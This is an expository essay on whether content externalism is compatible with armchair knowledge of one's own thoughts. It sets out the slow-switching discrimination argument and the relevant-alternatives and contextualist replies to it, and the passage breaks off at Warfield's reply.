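# The discrimination argument against knowing one's own thoughts, and the relevant-alternatives and reliabilist replies

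## Twin Earth, slow switching and knowledge of one's own thoughts

The discrimination argument starts from content externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. If externalism is true, two thoughts can be about different things and still seem exactly alike to the person who has them. The conclusion is that such a person does not know, merely by reflecting, which of the two thoughts he is having. Incompatibilists think that externalism conflicts with self-knowledge in this way, and compatibilists think that it does not. Many incompatibilists treat the conflict as a reason to reject externalism, but some would rather give up the self-knowledge.

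### Content externalism

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that matches Earth in almost every detail, down to people who speak English. The liquid in its seas and taps tastes like water and quenches thirst like water, but instead of H2O it is a compound with a long, complicated formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. People on Twin Earth call this liquid "water", though philosophers now often call it "twater".

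Putnam then turned the clock back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Take a man on Earth, Oscar, and his exact double on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same words running through his head. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" nonetheless applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ. His reason lay in how such words work. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that he and his neighbours usually call by that name, and it may take any amount of science to find out what is the same liquid as what. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody alive could have caught. So the two men mean different things by the word, although nothing inside them differs. (Human bodies consist largely of water, so a perfect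 double is strictly impossible. Philosophers treat that as an accident of the example and ignore it.)

Putnam was writing about words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* explains how his argument extends to thoughts. When Oscar says "water quenches thirst", he expresses a belief that is true if and only if H2O quenches thirst, while his double uses the same sentence to express a belief that is true if and only if XYZ does. Beliefs with different truth conditions are different beliefs, so Oscar has water thoughts and his double has twater thoughts.

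Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from physical surroundings to social ones. He described a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, but who also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor corrects him, explaining that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then supposed that the same man had lived the same life, with the same body and the same pains, and had heard the same words, and that the only difference was in how other people used "arthritis". In this community, doctors and dictionaries apply the word to various other rheumatic ailments too, including the one in his thigh. The word does not mean arthritis there, so when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true.

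British and American English swap the references of "chicory" and "endive", which provides a real-life example of the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) credits the example to Peter Ludlow and describes a Briton and an American who cannot tell the two plants apart by sight or taste. The two people may be internally alike in every relevant respect, yet when each thinks "chicory is delicious", they are thinking about different plants.

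Sources differ on how widely philosophers accept externalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers of the early twenty-first century denied it. But in a 2009 PhilPapers poll, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 51.1 per cent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, while 20 per cent took the opposite view and the rest gave some other answer. Tim Crane, who rejects externalism, argues that Burge's patient has the same concept in both communities, the broad one that covers thighs, and that in the first community he picks the wrong word for his belief. Other critics accept that thoughts have the sort of content Putnam and Burge describe but add a second, "narrow" sort that doubles always share. Externalism is a premise of the discrimination argument, so anyone who rejects externalism outright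 can reject the argument too.

### Knowing one's thoughts from the armchair

Armchair knowledge is knowledge a person has without investigating their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* defines it as knowledge by means other than the five senses and gives pure mathematics and introspection as examples.

People ordinarily credit one another with this kind of knowledge of their own thoughts. Someone who thinks that water is wet doesn't examine any water to find out what his thought is about, and it would seem odd to ask him to. In *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, John Gibbons (1996) says that he could be wrong in believing that water is wet, because that belief is about the world. But it is hard to see how he could be wrong in believing that he believes it, short of self-deception or some confusion about concepts. Descartes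 went further and thought he could be certain of what he was thinking while he suspended judgment on everything outside his mind.

A judgment about one's own thought, such as "I am thinking that water is wet", is second-order, while the thought it reports, that water is wet, is first-order. The knowledge in dispute is only knowledge of the content of one's current thought, which a person could have while ignorant of his motives or buried wishes. Psychologists have gathered considerable evidence that people misread their own minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, evidence of frequent error does not show that error is the norm, and it may not count against the simplest second-order judgments.

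The claim that a person has special knowledge of his own mind can mean two things. One is that he knows it better than other people do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Alex Byrne, calls privileged access. The other is that he knows it in a different way from other people, which is called peculiar access. Either can hold without the other. Gilbert Ryle thought that people learn about their own minds in much the same way that others learn about them, by observing behaviour. On that view, a man has no peculiar access to his own mind, but he may still know it best because he is always present to observe himself. Klaas Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, describes a race of beings who know one another's minds as well as they know their own. If they know their own minds by introspection and their neighbours' by some other route, they have peculiar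 access without privileged access.

Whether a person knows something from the armchair depends on how he knows it. If a man had to send a sample of his tap water to a laboratory before he knew what he was thinking, he would not know it from the armchair, even if he knew it sooner and better than his neighbours did.

Both sides in the debate usually reject as too quick the argument that externalism puts everyone in this man's position. According to that argument, surroundings help to fix the content of a thought, so a person must study his surroundings to know the content. Burge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, responds by comparing knowledge of one's thoughts with perception. A person can know by sight that there is a cup on the table without knowing anything about the many conditions that seeing it depends on. Knowledge of one's thoughts could likewise depend on conditions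 that one has never looked into. An incompatibilist therefore needs a case in which the thinker's ignorance of his surroundings undermines his knowledge of his own thoughts.

### Oscar's move

Burge presented the slow-switching case in a 1988 paper, and Paul Boghossian based arguments against externalist self-knowledge on it the following year. In the case, a thinker is moved without his knowledge to a look-alike environment and stays there until his words and thoughts take on the local content. The details below largely follow Gibbons's version.

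In this version, Oscar lives in the present day, knows no chemistry and has spent his whole life on Earth. One night, someone carries him to Twin Earth while he sleeps. He wakes in a room that looks like his own, goes to the kitchen and fills a glass. He says, "That's water," but he is wrong, because his word "water" still means what it meant the day before and the glass contains XYZ.

Nobody tells him about the switch, and he stays. He drinks twater, washes in it and talks about it with neighbours who have never come across anything else. Externalists generally agree that after several years of this, his word "water" has come to refer to the local liquid. When he fills a glass and says "That's water" again, he expresses a twater thought, and this time he is right.

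No one has said exactly when the change happens. Jane Heal, whose discussion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* summarises, points out that if someone asked Oscar in the first few days what he meant by "water", he would list a mixture of things: what he bathed in last week, what is in this glass and what he skated on last winter. Building on Putnam's account of the word, she suggests that the switch has happened once Oscar uses samples from the new planet, which he remembers and can recognise again, as the standard for what else counts as "water". This leaves an indefinite middle period, but that does little damage to the case, which needs only some times when Oscar is definitely thinking about water and others when he is definitely thinking about twater.

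Oscar never feels anything change. The liquid tastes the same, the same sentence runs through his head, and according to Gibbons there is no qualitative difference between believing that water is wet and believing that twater is. In Burge's original version, which Kraay quotes, the thinker goes back and forth between the planets for decades. Someone then tells him about the switches and asks him when they took place, but he cannot work this out by comparing his thoughts.

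Oscar is still right about his own thoughts. On Earth, his judgment "I am thinking that water is wet" reports a water thought. Years later on Twin Earth, the same words report a twater thought and are again true, because the second-order judgment takes its content from the thought it is about. Burge's account of such judgments as self-verifying starts from this point. But Oscar would have noticed no difference had his thought been the other one, so it is in doubt whether being right in this way amounts to knowing.

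### Replacement or addition

The story leaves open which concepts Oscar ends up with. On the replacement reading, a concept of twater has replaced his concept of water. On the addition reading, he has both concepts, and his word "water" has become ambiguous without his noticing. It expresses the new concept when he asks a waiter on Twin Earth for a glass of water and the old one when he talks about his childhood.

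The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats replacement as the default in the literature. Burge has said he never had replacement in mind and thought it clearly implausible. Gibbons also prefers addition, arguing that contact with a new substance can easily give a person a new concept, but it is unclear how it could take an old one away. If Oscar says he remembers his first swim in the sea and how salty the water was, he seems to be thinking about the stuff he swam in.

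Gibbons argues by example that a single person can have two concepts he cannot tell apart. A man has two look-alike cousins named Vinnie, one on each side of the family, but believes there is only one. At dinner with his mother's relatives, he recalls a wedding and remarks that Vinnie can dance. Hours later, among his father's relatives, he recalls a party and makes the same remark. The memory behind each remark and the company he is in determine which cousin it is about, and the cousin is different each time. So two thoughts that seem the same to him can be about different people.

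Ludlow, by contrast, argues that an externalist should take present surroundings to determine the content of present thoughts, including memories. Kraay replies that Ludlow is assuming what he needs to prove, since on Burge's externalism the content of a memory depends on the thought it preserves. Ludlow also raises a problem for addition. Oscar might reason that he is thinking that water is wet, that he thought so years ago too, and that he has therefore thought it at least twice. If the first premise is about twater and the second is about water, the reasoning fails, and Oscar has no way of noticing. Kraay accepts this but finds it no worse than the mistake of someone who sees Venus in the evening and again in the morning and counts two stars. He thinks addition is the better reading overall, though he grants that the evidence does not settle the question. Oscar's new concept might also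 cover both liquids, or there might be no fact about which concept he is using.

The choice matters because slow switching is used in more than one argument. The memory argument is that Oscar, who has forgotten nothing, does not know after the switch what he was thinking before it, and so never knew it. This assumes that his new concept replaces the old one. If Oscar still has his old concept, he may well remember his old thoughts, and Kraay concludes that the argument is then no longer compelling. Boghossian, who devised the argument, called the addition reading perfectly coherent and more interesting, but followed the tradition of assuming replacement. A further argument, which needs no switching, is that an externalist with armchair knowledge of his thoughts could deduce from them that his surroundings contain water or other people who have the concept of it, and nobody should be able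 to learn that without looking.

The discrimination argument is about the thought Oscar is having now, and it depends on the claim that he must be able to rule out the twin of that thought. Against this argument, the replacement reading serves the externalist better than the addition reading. Under replacement, Oscar has only one of the two concepts once the switch is complete, and he would have needed a different history to have the other thought. Under addition, he can have both thoughts on the same afternoon, and a change of topic can take him from one to the other. An externalist who adopts the addition reading to escape the memory argument therefore makes the twater thought a much closer alternative.

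## The argument that knowing a thought requires ruling out its twin

Oscar's judgments about his own thoughts are true, but so are some lucky guesses, and those aren't knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires. The discrimination argument assumes that a person must be able to tell what he knows apart from whatever he might easily have confused it with.

### Henry and the barns

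Alvin Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, made the best-known case for this answer. Henry is driving through the countryside and naming things they pass for his son, including a barn. He has excellent eyesight, the barn is in full view and there is little traffic to distract him. Most people would say he knows it is a barn. Now suppose that Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts, so well made that travellers always take them for barns. He hasn't come across one yet, and he is looking at a real barn. But if a facade had stood on that spot, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman thinks most people who learned this would take back the claim that Henry knows.

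In both versions, Henry's belief is true, he has the same evidence, and the barn itself causes the belief. Goldman concluded that neither the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief nor the causal theory he had proposed nine years earlier could explain the change of verdict. He proposed instead that a person knows something only if they can discriminate the actual state of affairs from every relevant possible one in which it is false.

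The principle requires people to rule out only relevant alternatives. If they had to rule out every logical possibility, they would know almost nothing about the world. A barn-like object could always be a facade, but that possibility is relevant for Henry because his district contains facades.

Goldman did not settle what makes a possibility relevant. He asked whether facades in Sweden would be enough to make one relevant, or even a single facade that once stood there but no longer does. He observed that people are more inclined to take an alternative seriously if it is likely or close to how things actually are, but also if someone has just mentioned it, as in a class on Descartes's demon. He was drawn to the view that the meaning of "know" does not fix one correct set of alternatives for each situation, though he stayed officially neutral. If that view is right, there may be no single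 correct answer to whether Oscar knows what he is thinking, even given all the facts about his travels.

Goldman tests whether someone can discriminate by asking what the person would have believed if the alternative had been true. Sam sees Judy and correctly takes her for Judy, but she has an identical twin, Trudy, who might well have been there instead. If Sam would have taken Trudy for Judy, he does not know that this is Judy. He may know if he regularly identifies both sisters correctly, even if he has no idea what cues he is using.

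### Boghossian's coins

Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, applied the idea of relevant alternatives to a person's own thoughts. He considered three ways someone might know a thought: by inferring it from other beliefs, by observing it inwardly, or on no evidence. He argued that each fails, and the discrimination argument comes from his case against inner observation.

He rejected inference partly because people do not normally need evidence to know what they are thinking. He also thought that self-knowledge could not all come from inference, at least if a belief is justified only when the believer grasps what supports it. To infer from one belief that he has another, a person would first have to know that he has the first. If all self-knowledge came from inference, he would have to infer that too, and so on without end.

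In arguing against the view that we know our thoughts by inner observation, Boghossian first considered the argument that a person would have to investigate his surroundings to know whether he was thinking about water or twater. Like Burge, he thought this argument was too quick. He replied that someone can know by looking that he has a dime in his hand without checking the area for counterfeit money or being able to tell a real dime from every imaginable fake. Similarly, twater is not a relevant alternative under normal circumstances.

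Slow switching makes the twin thought a relevant alternative for a thinker who has been through it, just as a fake dime is in a town with many counterfeits. The twin thought is relevant even if it seems far-fetched to the thinker, who has never heard of Twin Earth, because, as Boghossian writes, "Epistemic relevance is not a subjective concept." Similarly, a man who is unaware of the counterfeits around him does not know that his dime is genuine.

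On the replacement reading, the thinker lacks the concepts needed to frame the alternative. Boghossian thought this made no difference, because a man with no concept of counterfeit money likewise cannot frame the possibility that his dime is counterfeit. Anyone still worried could use the addition reading instead. But Boghossian admitted that it is then hard to say what makes a particular thought involve one concept rather than the other, since both thoughts play the same role in the thinker's reasoning and he expresses them in the same words.

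Boghossian argued that a thinker can't exclude the twin thought by looking inwards, because inspecting an object reveals only its intrinsic properties and never its relations to other things. Being a dime depends on social and economic arrangements, yet people recognise dimes at a glance. He replied that they can do so only because a dime has "ten cents" written on it and a distinctive size and design. He imagined a currency whose coins all have the same metal, shape, size and design, and in which a coin's value depends only on which mint struck it. Nobody could tell what such a coin was worth just by looking at it, because they would need to know something about its history. Boghossian held that thoughts are like these coins. Nothing intrinsic to Oscar's thought marks it as a water thought, so Oscar would have to work out its content from evidence about his surroundings, which he does not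 have.

Boghossian was not assuming that a person has to know all the facts that make a thing what it is. Someone can see that a coin is round without knowing how the molecules at its edge are arranged. But his claim that relations never show up on inspection is open to question. The lecture notes *Boghossian's argument that self-knowledge can be justified by neither inference nor introspection* (2004) list weight, wealth and, on some views, colour as possible counterexamples. Weight looks like a good one, because a stone's weight depends on which planet it is on, yet a person can feel it by picking the stone up. But the stone would feel different on the Moon, while nothing feels different to Oscar when his thoughts change. An incompatibilist can therefore give up the general principle and keep the narrower claim that nothing Oscar can observe in his thoughts varies with the liquid they are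 about.

Boghossian thought the problem would remain even if externalism were false. Many philosophers who think that content depends only on what is inside the thinker identify a thought's content with its causal role, meaning how it interacts with perception, other thoughts and action. Nobody can observe a causal role at a glance either. So it is unclear how a person could know by inner observation that he was thinking about water and not gin. Gin is a relevant alternative even in ordinary life. Since nearly everyone thinks people do know this kind of thing, one could take the example as evidence that self-knowledge does not work by inner observation.

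Boghossian did not believe that people are ignorant of their own thoughts. He called his result a paradox and said he was confident that one of the three ways of knowing would work. *Content and Justification*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his collected papers, reports that he still thought nobody had satisfactorily explained how people know their own minds if externalism is true.

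### The three premises

Suppose someone has carried Oscar back to Earth, as secretly as before, and he has been home long enough to think about water again. He judges, "I am thinking that water is wet." The argument that he does not know he is thinking this goes as follows.

1. Discrimination requirement: a person knows something from the armchair only if he can, from the armchair, tell it apart from every relevant alternative.
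2. Inability premise: Oscar cannot tell his water thoughts from twater thoughts from the armchair.
3. Relevance premise: for Oscar, having a twater thought is a relevant alternative to having a water thought.

Therefore, Oscar does not know from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet.

Less contrived examples than Henry's case also support the discrimination requirement. Milena Bartholain borrows one from the philosopher Jessica Brown in *Externalist Internalism* (2023), an Oxford doctoral thesis. A novice and an expert both correctly identify a crow. If many rooks live in the area and the novice can't tell them from crows, the expert knows that the bird is a crow but the novice does not. The expert would still know this if a rare look-alike lived in some remote region, because that bird is not a relevant alternative.

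The story supports the inability premise because Oscar cannot tell when his thoughts changed and would insist that they never did. One could deny the premise by appealing to the principle of transparency, which Boghossian examines in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*. The principle is that a thinker can always tell by introspection whether two of his thoughts involve the same concept. If externalists are right about slow switching, Oscar seems to be a counterexample to this principle.

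Oscar's history supports the relevance premise. In *Self-knowledge, Discriminability, and Demonstrative Thoughts*, Huiyuhl Yi (2020) describes a similar traveller, Sally. Yi argues that because Sally has gone back and forth so often, she could have been on Twin Earth having a twater thought at the moment she was on Earth having a water thought.

Yi's own version of the argument has two premises. The first is that if externalism is true, we cannot discriminate the content of our present thought a priori (roughly, without empirical investigation) from any relevant alternative. The second is that if we cannot do this, we do not know the content a priori. Here "any" has to mean "every", because Yi accepts that people on Earth can normally tell the thought that water is wet from the thought that gin is wet. This version is neater, but its first premise combines the inability premise with the relevance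 premise. A critic might therefore reject it for either of two very different reasons, that Oscar can tell the two thoughts apart or that the twin thought is not relevant. Yi's premise is also about "us", whereas the three premises above are only about Oscar and leave open whether the result extends to everyone else.

Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye also discussed the argument in 1998. According to Bartholain, they agree that externalism would face a serious objection if people had to research their surroundings to know their own thoughts, but they deny that self-knowledge requires discrimination, and so reject the discrimination requirement. Burge, Gibbons, John Heil, and Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens reject it too, at least for self-knowledge. Most of them hold that it is enough if a person's judgments about his thoughts are reliable or could not easily be false. Yi reports that Falvey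 and Owens also distinguish knowing a thought's content from knowing whether it is the same as another thought's.

Ted Warfield, Sarah Sawyer and Brown argue that the twin thought is not normally a relevant alternative for people who have never been switched. Even if they are right, Oscar himself may still fail to know what he is thinking.

Anthony Brueckner instead derives the requirement that Oscar rule out the twin thought from the principle that a person who knows something is in a position to know what it entails. Sanford Goldberg has developed a version of the argument about a traveller who has learned of the switches.

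### Comparing and responding

The word "discriminate" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, which Bartholain adopts, discriminating between two things means using one's knowledge that they are distinct, as when someone compares two shades of green and sees that they differ. In the second, it means responding differently to each thing when one meets it, without comparing them. Sam does this if he calls Judy "Judy" and Trudy "Trudy" whenever he meets one of them.

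Melchior (2020), in *A modal theory of discrimination*, gives an exact account of discrimination as differential response. He uses the notion of possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone, and counts a world as nearer the more it resembles the actual one. On his account, a person can discriminate *x* from *y* by a certain method if and only if two conditions hold:

- In the nearest worlds where the thing in question is *x* and he uses the method, he believes that it is *x*.
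- In the nearest worlds where the thing in question is *y* and he uses the method, he believes that it is *y*.

Melchior gives the example of twins, Anna and Hannah. Someone fails to discriminate between them by sight if he guesses at random which one he is looking at, or if he systematically mistakes each for the other. He also fails if he believes he is looking at Anna whichever twin he sees. Melchior calls this last kind of belief monotonous. Henry's belief that he is looking at a barn is monotonous, since he would believe the same thing if he were looking at a facade.

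Melchior's test is stricter than Goldman's. Goldman requires only that Sam would not have taken Trudy for Judy, while Melchior requires that Sam would have recognised her as Trudy. Melchior argues that a man who has never heard of Lamborghinis, and forms no belief about what they are when he sees one, does not discriminate them from Ferraris.

Melchior also distinguishes discrimination from safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all the nearest worlds where the person holds it. Suppose Anna lives next door to a man who has never heard of Hannah, and Hannah lives far away and never visits. His belief that he is looking at Anna is safe because he could not easily have been looking at Hannah. He still cannot tell the two apart, however. Melchior takes no position on whether knowledge requires discrimination.

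Oscar passes Melchior's test when the method is reflection and the things to discriminate are water thoughts and twater thoughts. In the nearest worlds where he has a water thought and reflects on it, he believes that he is having a water thought. In the nearest worlds where he has a twater thought, he is still on Twin Earth. His second-order judgment takes its content from the thought it is about, so there he believes that he is having a twater thought. If discriminating means responding differently, then, the inability premise is false. Oscar also passes Goldman's more lenient test, which Henry fails.

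If discriminating means comparing, the inability premise seems true, since Oscar can't tell that his thoughts on the two planets differ. But then the discrimination requirement must also be about comparing, or the argument uses "discriminate" in two senses. Henry's case does not show that knowledge requires an ability to compare, because he also lacks the ability to respond differently. From the road he could not see any difference between a barn and a facade, and he would call either one a barn. Goldman's treatment of Sam suggests that knowledge requires the ability to respond differently rather than to compare.

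The phrase "rule out" is similarly ambiguous. *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge* distinguishes an internalist sense from an externalist one. In the internalist sense, a person rules out a possibility if he has available evidence that warrants believing it false. In the externalist sense, it is enough that his beliefs track the truth or come from reliable mechanisms. Oscar has no such evidence against the twin thought, but his beliefs can still track which thought he is having.

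Oscar's success on Melchior's test is also limited. Boghossian points out that a second-order judgment guarantees its own truth only if it contains the thought it is about. "I just now thought that water is wet" has no such guarantee. Suppose Oscar has both concepts. He remembers a lake on Twin Earth and thinks how cold the water was, which is a twater thought. Then somebody hands him a glass of water and he judges, "I was just thinking about water." If he is now using his concept of water, the judgment is false, and he would not notice. Burge could reply that when Oscar recalls his earlier thought, his memory preserves the concept that was in it. But this reply depends on how memory works, unlike the guarantee for judgments that contain the thought they are about.

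### Bartholain's defence of the argument

Bartholain provides the most developed recent defence of the argument. She first considers why Oscar's way of responding differently might fall short of knowledge. If the bird had been a rook, the expert would not have believed it was a crow, because she would have seen the difference. Oscar likewise would not have believed he was having a water thought if he had been having a twater thought, but not because he would have told the two apart. His judgment is true in the way that "I exist" is true whenever anyone thinks it. A person's ability to tell things apart usually protects his beliefs from error, but something else protects Oscar's belief in this case.

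Bartholain does not claim to have proved the discrimination requirement this way, but she assumes it for the rest of her discussion. She says that slow switching is one of the few cases in which a belief is safe although the believer cannot discriminate, and that systematic research on how safety and discrimination are connected has barely begun. There are therefore few other examples to test the requirement against. A compatibilist can accept her contrast between Oscar and the expert and still hold that protection from error is enough for knowledge, whatever its source.

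Following Brown, she also supports the inability premise with three tests of whether Oscar can tell his thoughts apart. He should be able to notice when they change, reliably judge whether two of them are the same, and act differently depending on which one he is having. He fails the first two by the terms of the story. For the third, she imagines telling Oscar that externalism is true, that he will be moved to an environment where his word "water" will come to express a new concept, and that he must press a button as soon as this happens. Without more evidence about when the switch happens, he would do no better than chance.

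One might object that Oscar does act differently, because when thirsty he fetches water on Earth and twater on Twin Earth. Bartholain answers that even if these count as different actions, Oscar has no general ability to act on the difference between the two thoughts. If asked to clap when thinking about water and jump when thinking about twater, he could not do it.

Another objection is that Oscar may fail to tell his two thoughts apart only because of his memory. A man in a curtain shop may be unable to say whether a curtain matches his carpet at home, but he could tell if he had brought a piece of the carpet. Perhaps Oscar could also tell his thoughts apart if he still had the old one to compare with the new one. Bartholain replies that no one has any evidence for this. Oscar cannot set the two thoughts side by side, and he can't describe the old one in a way that distinguishes it from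 the new one. Her reply shows that the objection lacks support, though not that it is false.

She also makes the conclusion stronger. Most versions of the argument concern what a person can know without empirical evidence, but hers concerns what she calls ready access, which covers whatever he can know from the evidence he already has, without significantly changing his epistemic situation. Some externalists think that people know their own minds partly by knowing the world around them, and they might accept losing knowledge that is independent of all observation. Bartholain's version threatens their view too, because Oscar can't tell from anything he has already observed which liquid he is thinking about.

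Stubbs (2021) disagrees with her. In his doctoral thesis at Sheffield, he found the most prominent arguments for incompatibility unconvincing, though he offered a new one.

### From Oscar to everyone else

To conclude that externalism is incompatible with armchair knowledge, an incompatibilist has to generalize from Oscar's case. The easiest way is to claim that people have armchair knowledge of their thoughts whatever their history. If externalism is true, a switch like Oscar's is possible, and if the argument about him is sound, anyone who has been switched lacks this knowledge. Externalism would then be incompatible with people *necessarily* knowing their own thoughts from the armchair. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* treats this result as significant because it would rule out the standard Cartesian picture of the mind, but allows that people who are never switched might still know what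 they are thinking.

An incompatibilist might go further and argue that if Oscar doesn't know what he is thinking, an ordinary person doesn't either, because things seem just the same to both and so they have the same evidence. The barn case counts against this step. Henry has the same evidence whether or not there are facades in the district, but Goldman holds that he knows only if there are none. Boghossian's reply about counterfeit money has the same consequence, because if relevance does not depend on how things seem to the thinker, an ordinary person may know what he is thinking even if Oscar does not.

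It is also unclear what an ordinary person is supposed to be unable to tell apart. He has never been to Twin Earth, so he has no past twater thoughts and can think of the twin thought only under some description. Bartholain, drawing on Katalin Farkas, shows that the choice of description matters. If the person thinks of it as a thought that someone on another planet has about another liquid, he can easily tell that it isn't his. Other descriptions make the task too hard. A man who knows no chemistry cannot say whether he means the same by "water" as people on a planet where the word stands for C2H4O2. That is acetic acid, which he would never confuse with water if he drank it, so his ignorance has nothing to do with externalism.

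Bartholain's solution is to describe the twin thought as one that belongs to Oscar's double, whose surroundings Oscar does not readily know to differ from his own. Under that description, Oscar can't tell his own thought from his double's. If she is right, an ordinary person is no better than Oscar at telling water thoughts from twater thoughts.

If the argument were sound and applied to ordinary people, we would face a difficult choice between giving up externalism and giving up self-knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many current theories of content more or less entail externalism, so rejecting it would mean rejecting them too. Boghossian thinks that giving up self-knowledge is not a serious option either, because concepts such as intentional action presuppose it.

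The argument applies to ordinary people only if twin thoughts are relevant alternatives for them. Warfield argues they usually are not, but Bartholain thinks they sometimes are. Although nobody moves between planets, people do move between communities that use the same word differently. For example, British speakers call "chicory" what American speakers call "endive", and vice versa.

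## The reply that twin thoughts are usually irrelevant

Real people spend their whole lives on one planet, so on this view the twater thought is not a relevant alternative for most of them. A compatibilist can therefore accept that knowing a thought requires telling it apart from every relevant alternative, and that nobody can tell water thoughts from twater thoughts, but still hold that nearly everyone knows what they are thinking. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what makes an alternative relevant, and on what a compatibilist says about the few people for whom the twater thought is relevant.

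### Which alternatives a knower must eliminate

Goldman (1976) connected the discrimination requirement to an old use of "know" that survives in phrases such as "he doesn't know right from left". In this sense, knowing one thing from another means telling them apart.

Fred Dretske (1981) observes in *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge* that knowing a fact does not come in degrees. One person can be wealthier than another, but if two people both know that the shop is shut, neither knows it more. Evidence does come in degrees, however, and people's evidence hardly ever excludes every way of being wrong. Dretske therefore defines knowledge as "an evidential state in which all relevant alternatives [to what is known] are eliminated". Knowledge has no degrees on this definition because a person has to eliminate all of the relevant alternatives, and people can have it because they don't have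 to eliminate any others.

Vogel (1999), in *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory*, defines an alternative to a proposition as anything that cannot be true if the proposition is. On his account, eliminating an alternative requires enough evidence to know that it is false. Take Ruth, who has never left Earth and is thinking that water is wet. Reflection would presumably let her eliminate the possibility that she is thinking about gin instead, but it would not let her eliminate the possibility that she is thinking about twater, since it gives her no evidence either way. So her claim to know what she is thinking depends on her not having to eliminate the twater possibility.

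The theory's distinctive claim is that a person can know something while having no evidence against an irrelevant alternative. Dretske's best-known example is a zoo visitor who knows that an animal is a zebra without having checked that it isn't a painted mule. Vogel doubts that such examples support the theory. Someone driving along an ordinary road has good reason to think that the barn he sees isn't a facade, because building facades takes a lot of effort and rarely serves any purpose. If he has evidence that the barn isn't a facade, there is no need to say that he may ignore that possibility.

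Ruth also has good reasons to think that nobody has ever moved her between planets. But they come from what she has learned about rockets, distances and what other people can do, so knowledge that rested on them would not be armchair knowledge. A compatibilist who wants to defend armchair knowledge therefore can't use Vogel's explanation. He has to side with Dretske and hold that some alternatives are so remote that a person needs no evidence against them.

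### Circumstances or standards

In an earlier paper, Dretske described a relevant alternative as one that might have come about in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not. On this account, relevance depends on the knower's surroundings and history, whether or not he is aware of them. *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure* (Stine 1976) quotes D. M. Armstrong's comparison of knowers to thermometers. Armstrong thought that being reliable only in a certain sort of environment is not a conclusive objection to a thermometer, and that a person could likewise have knowledge if his beliefs were reliable in the sort of environment he was in.

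Applied to thoughts, this answer distinguishes Ruth from the switched thinker. Given her life, Ruth could not easily have had a twater thought this morning, but the switched thinker, who is repeatedly moved between Earth and Twin Earth, easily could have.

Stine thought that Dretske's "might" made too many alternatives relevant. She counted an alternative as relevant only when there is a reason to believe that it actually holds, not just that it could. Descartes may have had some reason to think that there could be an evil demon, but he surely had no reason to think that there was one. The knower need not have this reason. Stine agreed that the papier-mâché facades make it a relevant alternative that Henry is seeing a facade, even though he has no idea they are there. So her stricter test seems to give the same results for thoughts as Dretske's. Anyone who knows the traveller's history has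 some reason to suspect that a particular "water" thought of his is about twater, and nobody has any such reason in Ruth's case.

Stine also held that the standards for knowledge vary with the setting. People apply one standard in the street, another in a classroom and another in a law court, and she saw no reason philosophers should not have their own. By some extreme standard, there may even be some reason to believe in the demon. She thought a sceptic who adopts such a standard is exploiting a real feature of the concept of knowledge, but would be wrong to accuse everyone else of speaking loosely when they say they know things.

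David Lewis and Keith DeRose are among the philosophers who developed this idea into contextualism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, contextualists hold that the standards for knowledge are unusually high in some contexts and comparatively low in most, and they argue that this explains why sceptical arguments can seem convincing even though people ordinarily credit one another with knowledge. The context of the person ascribing the knowledge sets the standard, so the same thinker, with the same evidence, may count as knowing something in one conversation but not in another.

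The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2002 paper by Jakob Hohwy as applying this approach to self-knowledge. On this view, slow switching is a bizarre possibility like the evil demon, and taking it seriously raises the standards for knowledge. Over tea, a friend may correctly say that Ruth knows what she is thinking, while a philosopher who has just told a seminar about Oscar may correctly say that she does not, although nothing about Ruth has changed.

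This gives the compatibilist a good explanation of why the discrimination argument can seem convincing even to people who have never doubted that they know their own thoughts. Awkwardly, it also implies that people may be unable to claim truly that they have self-knowledge while they are discussing whether externalism leaves room for it.

The ascriber's standards also cannot determine by themselves which alternatives are relevant. If they did, a neighbour on Twin Earth who had never heard of switching could truly say that Oscar knows what he is thinking, and a passenger who didn't know about the fake barns could truly say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn. Boghossian denied that relevance is subjective to rule out such verdicts. A contextualist who agrees with him about Oscar must also take the thinker's actual history into account.

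Vogel concludes that there is no principled way to separate relevant alternatives from irrelevant ones. If he is right, it may be hard to say whether the twin thought is relevant for a man who was switched once, forty years ago, and brought home a few years later. The compatibilist can accept unclear cases as long as Ruth's case is clear. But if nothing distinguishes relevant alternatives from irrelevant ones, the compatibilist loses his reason for saying that Ruth may ignore the twater thought.

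### Warfield on what incompatibility requires

Warfield gave the reply its standard form in a 1992 paper, *Privileged Self-Knowledge and Externalism Are Compatible*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he argues that even if a switched thinker does not know what he is thinking, this shows only that externalism does not guarantee self-knowledge. To show that the two are incompatible, one would have to show that externalism deprives every possible thinker of self-knowledge.

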